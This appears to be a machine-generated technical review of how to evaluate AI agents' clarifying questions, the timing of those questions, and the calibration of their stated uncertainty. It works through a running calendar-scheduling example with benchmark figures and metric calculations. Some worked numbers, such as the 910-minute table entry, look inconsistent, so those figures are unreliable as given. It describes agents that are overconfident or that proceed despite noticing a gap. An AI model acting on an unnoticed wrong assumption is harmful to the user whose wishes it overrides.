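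In the tests, GPT5-Coder and Aider (a coding program running GPT-5) needed about the same number of turns, 1.49 and 1.58. But GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing conditions and Aider only 40%, so their combined scores were 0.72 and 0.29. The instructions encouraged clarification, so these figures don't show whether the agents would have asked unprompted.

None of the three scores counts the number of questions, so an agent that asked forty questions in its first message could get full marks. Ask-F1 would penalise that agent, but it also gives too little credit for sensibly combined questions, because its judge matches each question to at most one missing item. If Maya's agent asks, "Does any meeting have to stay on Friday, and do clients need to agree first?", it gets credit for one item, although one short reply would settle both. Pu and colleagues also treat compound questions as a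 fault, the most common one in their data, whereas Li and colleagues praise GPT5-Coder for combining its questions. Two evaluators could therefore rank the same agents in opposite orders, so evaluators should report how they count combined questions.

Ask-F1 also treats all missing items alike and gives no credit for a good assumption. Suppose three agents handle Maya's request. Each question takes her 2 minutes, and reading four stated assumptions takes her 1 minute.

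| Agent | Ask-F1 | Minutes Maya spends or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about all six requirements | 1.00 | 12 |
| Asks about everything except the budget review | 0.91 | 910 |
| Asks about the budget review and the client, and states four correct assumptions | 0.50 | 5 |

The agent with the lowest Ask-F1 serves her best. Even if all four assumptions were wrong and she overlooked every one, she would lose 55 minutes, compared with the 910 she loses with the second agent.

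HiL-Bench largely avoids this problem by design, since it includes only items that an agent can't guess and that ruin the task if the agent gets them wrong, so not asking about one is always a mistake. Most ordinary requests also contain items that the agent can look up or safely assume, so for Maya the evaluator should add up the minutes and use Ask-F1 only to explain what took the time.

### When the question comes

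A good question can come too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how the value of an answer changes during a task. They used 84 of the shortened tasks from LHAW and turned off the agent's ability to ask. Instead, a message from the user supplied the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps the agent would normally need. On the tool-use tasks, the probability of succeeding at least once in three attempts was:

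| Missing information | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Supplied at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input, such as which file to use | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

Information about the goal was almost as useful after 10% of the steps as at the start, but it had lost most of its value by 30%. Information about inputs was less useful at the start, but its value fell more slowly, perhaps because agents can find some of it on their own. At 90%, input information did more harm than good.

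Gulati and colleagues state in their summary that any clarification after the halfway point is worse than none, but their results for constraints on programming tasks contradict this. On those tasks, the success rate was 0.81 when agents received the information early, 0.68 when they received it 90% of the way through, and 0.56 when they never received it. Each curve for the tool-use tasks also rests on only 5 to 28 pairings of a model with a task, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

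In a separate set of 300 office sessions, agents could ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Both averages are much too late for questions about the goal.

This finding is consistent with the drop from 61% to 11% if the agent reads first and changes things later. Agents have to start work to discover many of the gaps, but they can start by reading. Maya's agent can ask at once about anything unclear in her sentence, look through the calendar, and then ask about the budget review, all before it moves any meetings.

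Ask-F1 doesn't measure when the agent asks, so a question about the client's agreement counts the same whether the agent asks it before or after the client has received a cancellation. An evaluator can correct this by counting an item as resolved only if the agent asked about it before its first action that depended on the answer.

### Whether the user can answer

None of these benchmarks has a real person answer the agent's questions. The simulated person in HiL-Bench always knows the exact answer and gives it at once, but real users often don't. In the conversations that Wen and colleagues collected, more than a third of the incomplete first queries lacked technical terms, and some of the researchers may not have known those terms until they read the agent's first report. Asking those researchers for the right term would have been pointless, but an agent could have described two or three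 possible topics and let them choose.

Thursday at 7 p.m. poses a similar problem because Maya has no view on it yet. The evaluator can test how an agent handles this by having the simulated user sometimes reply "I don't know" or "whatever you think", or not reply at all. The evaluator then scores separately how many items the agent asked about and how many it resolved. Suppose the agent asks about five of the six missing requirements, but Maya can settle only four. The agent noticed 83% of what was missing, but it should still treat two requirements as open.

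The removed items may also differ from what people naturally leave out. Two of the studies checked for this. Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o compare human-written queries with ones shortened by a language model, and it identified the artificial ones only 58% and 54% of the time in two rounds. Li and colleagues had two experts rate the naturalness of 50 of the study's incomplete requests, which averaged 4.12 out of 5, compared with 4.25 for real questions from a programming forum.

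Both tests show that the wording sounds natural, but not that a person would have left out those particular items. A request can read smoothly and still lack something nobody would forget to mention. HiL-Bench is the furthest from ordinary use, because its missing items never include anything an experienced programmer could guess. An agent that resolves half of those items may therefore do much better on an average request.

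The evaluator can find one user's natural omissions in her old conversations. Whenever Maya has followed up a request with "no, not that one" or "you should have checked with them first", her first message is an incomplete request and her correction supplies the missing item. Twenty such pairs would make a small test, but each would contain something she actually left out.

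## Checking whether the agent's stated uncertainty matches its errors

The agent decides whether to ask a question by weighing the downside of asking against its own estimate of its chance of error. For the client call, it should ask if that chance is above 4%. If Maya's agent puts the chance at 2% when it is really 20%, it will skip a question worth asking. An evaluator therefore needs to check the agent's estimates against the mistakes it makes.

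### Two kinds of doubt

A single confidence number doesn't show whether the agent is unsure what the user wants or unsure whether its actions will succeed. Suppose the agent reports that it is 60% confident of handling Maya's Friday meetings correctly. It may not know whether the budget review can move, in which case it should ask Maya. Or it may know exactly what she wants but doubt that the calendar service will save every change. Maya can't help with that, so the agent should check the calendar after each change.

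In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the agent state two numbers: its confidence that its next action will bring the task closer to completion, and its request uncertainty, an estimate of how much the request leaves unclear about what the user wants.

Researchers more often divide uncertainty into a part that more information could reduce (epistemic) and a part that it couldn't (aleatoric). Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that this division breaks down once an agent can ask questions. Maya's sentence and calendar don't settle whether the review may move, so the doubt looks irreducible. But it also looks reducible, because one question would remove it. They cite an argument from engineering that a doubt counts as reducible until the agent decides to stop asking, which would make the label depend more on the agent's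 plans than on the doubt itself.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey, shows the confusion. It classifies an underspecified instruction as irreducible uncertainty, then recommends asking the user about it, which could reduce the uncertainty. An evaluator would find it more useful to record who or what can settle each doubt, whether Maya, the calendar, or nobody yet.

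Kirchhof and colleagues also argue that people learn more from an explanation than from a number, and Maya would prefer "I don't know whether the budget review can move" to "0.5". They accept that numbers work better when another program has to act on them. An evaluator needs numbers too, because only a number can be compared with how often the agent is wrong.

### Three scores on ten requests

Suppose an agent handles ten requests. Before each one, it states the probability that it has misunderstood something the user would insist on. The evaluator then compares its drafts with the users' recorded requirements:

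| Stated chance of misunderstanding | Requests | Misunderstood | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 40% | 5 | 3 | 60% |

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), the evaluator groups similar estimates, takes the gap between the average estimate and the observed share in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

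ECE = 0.5 × |0.20 − 0.10| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.40| = 0.15

The evaluator can also average the Brier scores described earlier, counting a misunderstanding as 1 and an understood request as 0:

Brier = (4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.225

ROC-AUC measures discrimination, the ability to rank misunderstood requests above understood ones, which neither formula measures directly. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen misunderstood request has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen understood one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The ten requests form 24 such pairs, of which 12 are in the right order, 10 are tied and 2 are in the wrong order, so the score is (12 + 10/2)/24, or 0.71.

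Now compare this agent with two others on the same requests:

| Agent | ECE | Brier | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| States 10% or 40%, as above | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| Always states 40% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| States 20% in place of 10%, and 60% in place of 40% | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |

Four of the ten requests went wrong, so the agent that always states 40% is perfectly calibrated. But its estimates are useless to Maya because they don't show which requests to worry about. The Brier score, where lower is better, rates this agent slightly worse than the first. Lin and colleagues explain that the score combines a penalty for poor calibration, a credit for separating risky cases from safe ones, and a term that depends only on the overall error rate. For the first agent, that is 0.025 − 0.040 + 0.240 = 0.225. The constant agent gets neither the penalty nor the credit, so it scores 0.240.

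The third agent shows that poor calibration is fairly easy to repair. The evaluator can measure how often the agent is wrong when it states a 10% chance of error and correct later estimates accordingly. Suppose a mistake would waste 15 minutes and a question takes 2, so the agent should ask when the chance of error is above 13%. If it states 10% but is wrong 20% of the time, it won't ask when it should. Correcting the estimate to 20% would make it ask, but this kind of correction can't improve the ranking.

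Ten requests are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few for a real test, because one more misunderstanding in either group would change that group's observed share of misunderstandings by 20 percentage points. ECE also depends on how the evaluator groups the estimates, and it tends to be too high when the groups are small. Simulating a perfectly calibrated agent on the same number of requests shows how much calibration error to expect from chance alone.

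### Where the number comes from

An evaluator can get an estimate of uncertainty in four main ways, depending on how much access the model's provider allows:

| Source | What the evaluator does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in words | Asks the agent for a probability | Ordinary use of the model |
| Token probabilities | Checks how strongly the model favoured each piece of text it wrote | The probabilities, which many commercial services withhold |
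| Repeated sampling | Runs the request several times and measures disagreement | Ordinary use, at several times the price |
| Trained reader | Trains a separate program to predict errors from the model's internal activity | The model's internals and labelled examples |

When an agent states its uncertainty as a number, the wording of the question determines what the evaluator measures. One prompt in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) asks for the probability that a question is ambiguous because of unclear entities, unclear events or an unclear type of answer. Maya's sentence is barely ambiguous, so her agent could truthfully give a low number and still be about to move the budget review.

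Token probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording as well as meaning. A model may split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", although the answer is the same. Even so, token probabilities can predict an agent's failures better than its stated confidence does. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) found this with a small open model in all three environments tested. After the model was trained to state its confidence, its stated confidence became the better predictor.

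Repeated sampling needs only more calls to the same service, so Matsnev is too strict in ruling it out for commercial models. It may be too slow and expensive at every step of a long task, but an evaluator who measures once, before the agent acts, can usually collect ten drafts or ten sampled interpretations. Trained readers need the most access, and whether the activity they read shows awareness of a gap is a separate question.

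### Testing a separate number for the request

Matsnev used the cheapest source and had agents state their request uncertainty at every step, before choosing an action, on this scale:

- 0: the request settles everything, and only one interpretation is correct.
- 0.5: at least one choice is open, and the user probably has a preference they didn't state.
- 1: critical details are missing, and many interpretations are equally valid.

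The agent had to ask for clarification when its stated uncertainty was 0.5 or above. The tests used simulated shopping and household tasks, half of them deliberately underspecified. For the shopping tasks, Matsnev removed details such as colour but kept the type of product and the price. For the household tasks, he removed either the object or its destination, as in "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about an underspecified task, it received the full version.

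Five models attempted 100 tasks of each kind, once per method. Two comparison methods had the agent state only a single confidence number, which it either forgot after each step or kept in its history. All the agents could ask for clarification. Here, precision is the share of tasks the agent asked about that were underspecified, and recall is the share of underspecified tasks it asked about. Averaged over the five models, F1 was:

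| Method | Shopping | Household |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence number, forgotten | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| One confidence number, remembered | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Separate request uncertainty | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Always asking | 0.67 | 0.67 |

On the household tasks, the separate number raised F1 by 73% over the first method and 36% over the second. Matsnev's comparison doesn't include the last row, but it follows from the design. Because half the tasks are underspecified, an agent that always asks has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of about 0.67. The new method barely matches that F1 on household tasks and falls well short of it on shopping. Nahum and colleagues include "always clarify" and "never clarify" as reference policies when they test uncertainty scores as triggers for asking, and other evaluators should do the same.

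An agent that always asks can score well on F1, because F1 gives no credit for not asking when a request is already complete. Accuracy does, and an agent that always asks scores 50% on it. The separate number averaged 68% accuracy on household tasks but only 49% on shopping, so its advantage is real on household tasks, but it did no better than chance on shopping.

GPT-5.1 shows the contrast most clearly. On household tasks, it asked about 48% of the underspecified tasks, and 94% of the tasks it asked about were underspecified. On shopping tasks, it asked about only 10.5% of the underspecified ones, so its F1 was 0.15. This fits the earlier finding that agents overlook gaps that don't stop them from completing a task, since an agent can buy a shirt without knowing which colour the user wants.

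### Problems with the test

Matsnev also tried thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75 for asking. If the estimates stayed the same, raising the threshold could not make the agent ask more often, so recall could not rise. But recall on the shopping tasks rose from 64% to 83% for GLM-4.7 and from 58% to 70% for DeepSeek-v3.2 when the threshold went from 0.25 to 0.5. Matsnev reran the tasks for each threshold and included the threshold in the prompt, so the rise could come from variation between runs or from the change in the prompt. Small differences between methods are therefore unreliable. An evaluator should collect the estimates once, without mentioning a threshold, and then apply several thresholds to them.

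Stating more numbers may also distract the agent. Across all benchmarks and models, mean task success fell from 28.6% with the forgotten number to 27.8% with the remembered one and 27.0% with the separate request uncertainty. Matsnev calls this "capability dilution" and reports that failing agents spent much of their reasoning debating whether the goal was complete. With at most 2,500 runs per method, chance could explain the 1.6-point gap, but the drop was much larger in some cases. On simulated websites, GPT-5.1's success fell from 32.1% to 19.2%.

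Giving the job to a separate model may avoid this. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), a separately trained clarifier raised average success by 3.7% and added only 0.3 steps per task. Its training relied on the users' true goals, which an evaluator rarely knows outside a simulation.

GPT-5.1 was consistently overconfident in its actions, and its confidence was badly calibrated under every method, with errors between 0.24 and 0.66 across the five benchmarks. These figures don't measure the calibration of its request uncertainty, which Matsnev judged mainly by whether it made the agent ask at the right time. That calibration would be hard to test anyway, since 0.5 means that a choice is open, not that the agent has a 50% chance of getting it wrong. It would be better to ask Maya's agent how likely she is to reject the draft because of something she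 didn't mention, and then compare its answer with her verdict.

### When confidence only tracks length

Evaluators often combine the confidence an agent states at each step into one score for the whole task, for example by multiplying the numbers. An agent that states 0.9 at every step then scores 0.59 after five steps and 0.12 after twenty, although its stated confidence never changed. If failed tasks usually take more steps, a low score will predict failure even when the agent's stated confidence is unrelated to whether it succeeds.

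Matsnev tested this by replacing GPT-5.1's stated confidence with random numbers, one for each step, and separately with a score based only on the number of steps. On the household tasks, the ROC-AUC for predicting success or failure was:

| Score | One number, forgotten | One number, remembered | Separate request uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, multiplied | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
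| Random numbers, multiplied | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 1 divided by the number of steps | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Random numbers did about as well here as the score of 0.96, which would normally suggest that an agent's stated uncertainty closely matches its errors. The effect was weaker on shopping tasks, and on the simulated websites neither substitute did much better than chance.

The study's formula does not match its reported results. The formula takes a root of the product to adjust for the number of steps, which would remove most of the effect of length, so the random scores should average nearly 0.4. But the reported calibration errors imply an average close to zero, as a plain product would give. The warning therefore applies to multiplied confidence, and probably much less to a true geometric mean.

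Multiplying probabilities can give the wrong result even when each one is calibrated. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that each succeed half the time. Multiplying gives a 25% chance that both succeed, but the true chance is 50% if the same coin toss decides both, and zero if one succeeds only when the other fails. So an evaluator should ask the agent directly for its confidence in the whole draft, rather than multiply its confidence on each of Maya's six requirements.

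The evaluator can rule out an effect of length by comparing stated confidence with a baseline that uses only the number of steps so far. The total number of steps would be an unfair baseline for a warning given during the task, because nobody knows it until the task ends. In tests of up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that stated confidence did not consistently beat the baseline that used steps so far.

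Hathidara compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, at the same step, which removes the effects of length and difficulty. After a small model was trained on the outcomes of its own attempts, its calibration error on household tasks fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. From the first step, its confidence estimates predicted which tasks it was likely to fail, but they were much less able to predict which attempts at the same task would fail.

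An uncertainty estimate that Maya's agent gives before it acts can't depend on how long the task turns out to take, but it could depend on something equally superficial, such as how many meetings she has on Friday. The evaluator should check whether the estimate predicts misunderstandings better than the number of meetings does.

### Confidence before the agent starts

The best recent evidence on estimates made in advance comes from programming. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), agents estimated the chance that another agent built on the same model would complete each of 100 difficult tasks. The estimating agents could read the existing code but not change or run it.

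| Model | Actual success | Average estimate | ROC-AUC | Brier | Brier if it always stated the actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

All three models had worse Brier scores than the agent that always states the average. Newer models may do better. The rankings are also uncertain because there were only 100 tasks, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's ROC-AUC runs from 0.50 to 0.75.

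Seeing the finished code did not improve the agents' estimates. ROC-AUC was slightly lower for all three models, but not significantly. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution raises the agent's confidence. A draft calendar might have the same effect, so an evaluator could ask for the estimate before and after the agent writes its draft. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard statistical correction reduced the calibration error of the estimates made after seeing the code from 0.42 to 0.01, but it can't make the model better at telling good code from bad.

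Agents are similarly overconfident partway through long tasks. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents' confidence halfway through a task averaged 77%, but they completed only 31% of the tasks. The calibration error was 0.46, the same as the gap between those figures, which happens when an agent is overconfident at every confidence level.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested whether models act on their confidence estimates. It offered them a series of work contracts with a penalty for failure, and asked them to estimate their confidence and accept or decline each one. Maya's evaluator could do the same by telling the agent the penalty for a wrong draft and letting it act, ask or decline. This would show whether the agent states a doubt and then ignores it.

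All these studies measure the agent's doubt about whether it will succeed, which depends on both its skill and its understanding of the request. An evaluator can separate the two by asking the agent to estimate its chance of success on the original request, then again after adding all the missing information. If the agent's confidence hardly changes but its results improve greatly, it had not allowed for what the request left out.

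### Asking until one option remains

A method called conformal prediction can guarantee how often the agent keeps the correct interpretation among its candidates, even if its probabilities are badly calibrated. Suppose an evaluator has 19 past requests, each with a recorded correct interpretation. She lists the probabilities the agent gave to these correct interpretations from highest to lowest. For a 90% guarantee, she takes the value at position (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If that value is 0.30, then for a new request the agent will keep every interpretation it gives a probability of at least 0.30.

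KnowNo, a robot-planning method from *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), uses this to decide when to ask. The robot acts if only one option remains and otherwise asks a person. Suppose Maya's agent gives 0.55 to moving the budget review and 0.40 to leaving it in place. Both options remain, so it asks. If it gives 0.85 to moving only this week's team meeting and 0.15 to moving the whole series, only the first remains, so it acts. The agent makes a mistake only if the correct option has dropped out, which happens at most 10% of the time.

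*Introspective Planning* (2024) adapts the method to ambiguous instructions by having the robot reason about the possible meanings before choosing which to keep. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends it to teams of robots and states two conditions: the robots must carry out their plans without error, and the user must give correct help. Maya might not give correct help if the agent asks about something she hasn't thought through.

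*Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a chatbot that can ask several clarifying questions. A language model rates how ambiguous the user's question still is, and past conversations determine how low that rating must be before the chatbot answers. This guarantees that the question will be unambiguous at least a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%. Higher targets led to more questions, but the chatbot didn't simply ask as many as it could. An unambiguous request can still be underspecified, as Maya's is.

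The guarantee covers all requests together, including those the agent asks about. Suppose the agent acts alone on 50 of 100 requests and asks about the other 50, which it then gets right. It can make ten mistakes and still meet a 90% target, but its error rate on the 50 requests it handled alone is 20%. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports this pattern on medical questions. The target was 90%, but when the Qwen model had only one option left, that option was correct 84% to 87% of the time in English and 71% to 78% in Arabic. An evaluator should therefore report a separate error rate for the requests the agent handled without asking.

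The guarantee also weakens as the number of decisions grows. If the agent treats Maya's six requirements as separate decisions, each with a 95% guarantee, the guarantee of getting all six right may be as low as 70%. KnowNo avoids this by calibrating on whole sequences of steps.

New requests must also resemble past ones, and Maya's requests in her first week in London may not. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) adds checks for such changes to decide when an agent should continue, stop or ask for human review, but it has not yet been tested in a production system.

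A plain 90% guarantee also weights all mistakes equally. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues describe a more general version that limits the average of any chosen score, which an evaluator could apply to the minutes Maya loses. But guarding against rare, serious mistakes still requires a lot of data. To guarantee an error rate of at most 0.2%, the threshold for the budget review, an evaluator would need at least 499 past cases.

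More data won't help if the correct option is missing from the agent's list. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) points out that no threshold can keep an answer the model never produced. If Maya's agent never considers keeping the budget review on Friday, moving it may be the only option left, in which case the agent will act without asking.

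## Testing whether an agent can tell that its understanding is insufficient

Well-calibrated estimates don't help with a possibility the agent never considered, because it has no doubt to report. Whether the agent could have noticed the gap in its understanding depends on why the gap was hard to see.

### Three kinds of gap

Maya's request has gaps that the agent could notice at different points, or not at all:

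- Some gaps are visible in the request. Anyone who moves a meeting has to decide whether to tell the people invited, and Maya's sentence doesn't mention it.
- Others become visible only when the agent looks around. It has to open her calendars to learn that she has two, or that one call includes a client.
- A wrong belief can fill a gap, so that nothing seems to be missing. If the agent believes that internal meetings can always move, it already has an answer for the budget review.

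An agent can in principle detect a gap in the request as soon as it reads it, but it has to open the calendar to find a gap there. This is why Trinh and colleagues saw recall fall sharply when their agent had only the request. The evaluator should therefore collect the self-assessment after the agent has read everything available to it but before it changes anything.

An agent may find two possible readings of a request and pick one without telling the user. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) contains 173 questions about company filings, each with two defensible answers. For example, Meta's operating income for 2023 was $46.75 billion for the whole company but $62.87 billion for the segment that includes its apps. When GPT-4o had a passage containing both answers but could not ask the user for clarification, it gave the answer the user wanted 12.1% of the time and the other one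 37.0% of the time.

A gap in the agent's understanding is hardest to detect when the agent has filled it with a wrong belief, because it uses the same belief to estimate its chance of error. The agent can still learn from its record that it misses something in, say, one scheduling request in ten. It could then report a 10% chance of misunderstanding, even if it can't identify the mistake, and ask Maya whether it should know anything else about these meetings.

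People and models alike may miss some gaps in their understanding. Wang and colleagues included nine questions whose answers depend on when a company records its revenue. None of the models they tested asked about this, and neither did the two people with financial training who tried some of the same questions. With so few cases, the result may be due to unusual questions as much as to a weakness in the models.

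### The regress objection

To judge whether it has understood Maya, the agent has to compare its interpretation with what she wants. But its only account of what she wants is that interpretation, so it is comparing the interpretation with itself. Each time the agent checks again, it relies on the same beliefs.

This is a good argument against treating a self-assessment as proof, but a self-assessment can still be useful if the agent's estimate is higher when Maya would reject the draft than when she would accept it. The evaluator can check this against her verdicts. Something outside the agent can also correct the belief, even if the agent never doubted itself. Maya can object, or the agent can find an email that mentions the board's deadline.

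Past verdicts show how often the agent is wrong about a type of request, but not whether it is wrong about this Friday. To find that out, it still has to ask Maya or find evidence she left behind.

A second model is a weaker outside check. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which models could predict their own settings, such as how randomly they choose words, but predicted another model's settings just as well. If the same holds for understanding, another model could judge an agent's mistakes as well as the agent itself can. But the other model may share the agent's wrong belief, since developers train many models on similar text.

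Changing the reviewer's task may help more than repeating it. Kaddour and colleagues got the best-calibrated estimates when they told the reviewing agent to look for bugs. This may be because a reviewer that has to find a fault doesn't start by assuming the work is right.

### What models know about their own limits

Models have some knowledge of their limits. According to research reviewed in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), larger models give fairly well-calibrated probabilities on suitably formatted multiple-choice questions, and training can teach a model to predict whether it knows an answer. But the mechanism that judges whether a model knows about something appears to be separate from the one that retrieves the information. A model could therefore recognise a name and wrongly treat the subject as known, and something similar might happen with a familiar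 phrase like "budget review".

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* also found that every model overestimated its success rate before attempting 1,140 short programming tasks, but most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. In the experiment with work contracts, each model received nine offers in a row and was capable of about half the tasks. For each contract it accepted, it earned a dollar if it succeeded and lost a dollar if it failed. After eight offers, when it could see the results of the contracts it had accepted, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time.

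The models' decisions were roughly rational given those estimates, so the bad decisions came mostly from overconfidence. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the contracts, even though its stated confidence fell much less. An evaluator should therefore record what an agent does as well as the confidence it states.

Experience within a task did not reliably help either. On longer programming tasks, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models tested were significantly better at telling successes from failures at the end of a task than at the start. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

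A model that always reported which facts it lacked might still move Maya's budget review. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) uses questions that have definite answers the model lacks, such as a value the testers withheld from a document. Maya's unstated requirement resembles that value, but the testers' question identifies what is missing, while nobody asks Maya's agent whether the review can move.

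Factual questions also have answers that an outsider can look up, whereas only Maya can say what she wants, and on some points, such as a call on Thursday evening, she hasn't decided yet. Declining to answer is much safer when the question is factual. An agent that refused to assume anything about Maya's wishes couldn't reschedule a meeting, and many such assumptions would be right because she wants what most people want. A good agent should therefore guess more often about wishes than about facts, provided a mistake would do little harm.

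### Signs of a gap that the agent ignores

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, compared how often models recognize that a question is ambiguous with how often they seek clarification when asked to answer it. They used 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 575 of them ambiguous, and ten models released up to 2025. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified many of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. When simply asked to answer, even the models most likely to seek clarification did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

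The first result is less impressive because most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4, by contrast, recognised around 90% of the clear questions but only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones. An evaluator therefore has to report the recognition rates for both clear and ambiguous questions.

The models asked even less when they were given relevant passages from Wikipedia. Su and Cardie suggest that the passages make a question look answerable. Maya's agent could react to her calendar in the same way, since a page full of meetings gives it plenty to do. Gathering more context can reveal a gap in an agent's understanding, but it can also make the agent more ready to act.

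Agents don't always stop even when the task description is missing. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the description with "xxxx" partway through simulated household, science and shopping tasks. Agents could still produce a next action, and some wrote that the task was missing and then carried on.

Researchers have also looked inside models for signs that a question is ambiguous. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, on three small open models. The probes separated ambiguous questions from clear ones with 91% to 97% accuracy, and most of the signal came from a few neurons, sometimes just one. Changing those neurons' activity moved the models from direct answers towards refusals and requests for clarification.

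These results suggest that a model can register ambiguity without mentioning it, but there are simpler explanations. The clear questions contained details that the ambiguous ones lacked, such as a time or a place, so a probe could score well by detecting those details. Changing the neurons' activity provides stronger evidence because it shows that the activity affects behaviour. However, Zhang and colleagues chose the direction of the change partly from questions the models had already declined to answer directly, so it may represent a tendency to decline rather than ambiguity.

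Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their own probes. They compared each question with a version that included the missing context, and the two versions differed in length and vocabulary as well as in ambiguity. In a separate test without this comparison, a probe classified questions by which of two kinds of ambiguity they had and was right 80% of the time. Always naming the more common kind would have been right 60% of the time.

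Probes may help an evaluator find doubts that an agent has but doesn't act on, though they can't reveal information that never reached the agent. If nothing the agent can read depends on whether Maya's budget review can move, her sentence and her calendar produce the same activity inside the model either way, so no probe could have found the missing requirement.

### How often an agent must ask

If an agent can't always tell when it is wrong, it might ask at regular intervals instead. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved a result about how many questions this could take. In their model, an agent makes T decisions in a row. Each time, it either acts alone or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. A catastrophe is any harm that nobody can repair, and the agent's score is its chance of avoiding one throughout:

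chance of avoiding catastrophe = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Here μₜ is the probability that decision t causes no catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The agent never observes these probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor.

The theorem covers any agent whose number of questions grows more slowly than its number of decisions, so that it asks about an ever smaller share of them. In the worst case, the mentor is completely safe while the agent's chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 1.

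The proof divides the possible situations into many groups, where an answer about one group gives no information about the others. Suppose an agent makes a million decisions, asks 1,000 questions, and faces about 31,600 such groups. It never asks about at least 97% of the groups, so it has to guess in those, and about half its guesses are wrong. In a case like the one in the proof, a wrong guess might carry an average risk of catastrophe of about 8 in a million. Nearly half a million wrong guesses would leave the agent with about a 2% chance of avoiding one.

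The result is much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that the agent could learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. In the method Plaut and colleagues give for this case, the agent follows the pattern it has learned so far but occasionally asks the mentor at random. It also asks whenever a situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. As the number of decisions grows, both the extra risk and the share of decisions that need a question approach zero.

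The share may fall very slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantee allows it to fall as slowly as T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of decisions and n is the number of features that describe a situation. After a million decisions, that factor is 0.1 with one feature but about 0.72 with ten.

The rule for unfamiliar situations partly answers the regress objection, because it measures distance from past cases instead of asking the agent whether it understands. But it assumes that what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. This assumption fails for the budget review if its calendar entry looks like that of any other internal meeting, and the agent would then find it familiar and move it.

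The theorem is also about the worst case, and Maya's calendar isn't designed to defeat her agent, so the theorem doesn't predict how many questions she should expect. It does show that an agent can't guarantee both that it will avoid irreparable harm and that it will ask questions less and less often, unless someone can justify assuming that its user's wishes are learnable.

### A validation procedure

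Suppose an agent flags a request when it judges that its understanding is insufficient, and names what it thinks is missing. An evaluator can test these flags as follows:

1. Write each request in a complete and an incomplete version, and add harmless details to the shorter one so that length doesn't give it away.
2. Have users label each version before they see the agent's flag or its draft.
3. Compare the flags with trivial predictors, such as always flagging, never flagging, and flagging short requests.
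4. Give a second model the same material and have it predict which requests the agent has misunderstood.
5. Repeat the test in a domain that played no part in developing the agent or choosing its threshold.
6. Supply the item the agent flagged and check whether its draft changes for the better.

The evaluator should test the agent inside the software it will use. When Huang and colleagues ran the same five models in four agent programs, the models asked for clarification in 26.6% of incomplete tasks in one program and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the others.

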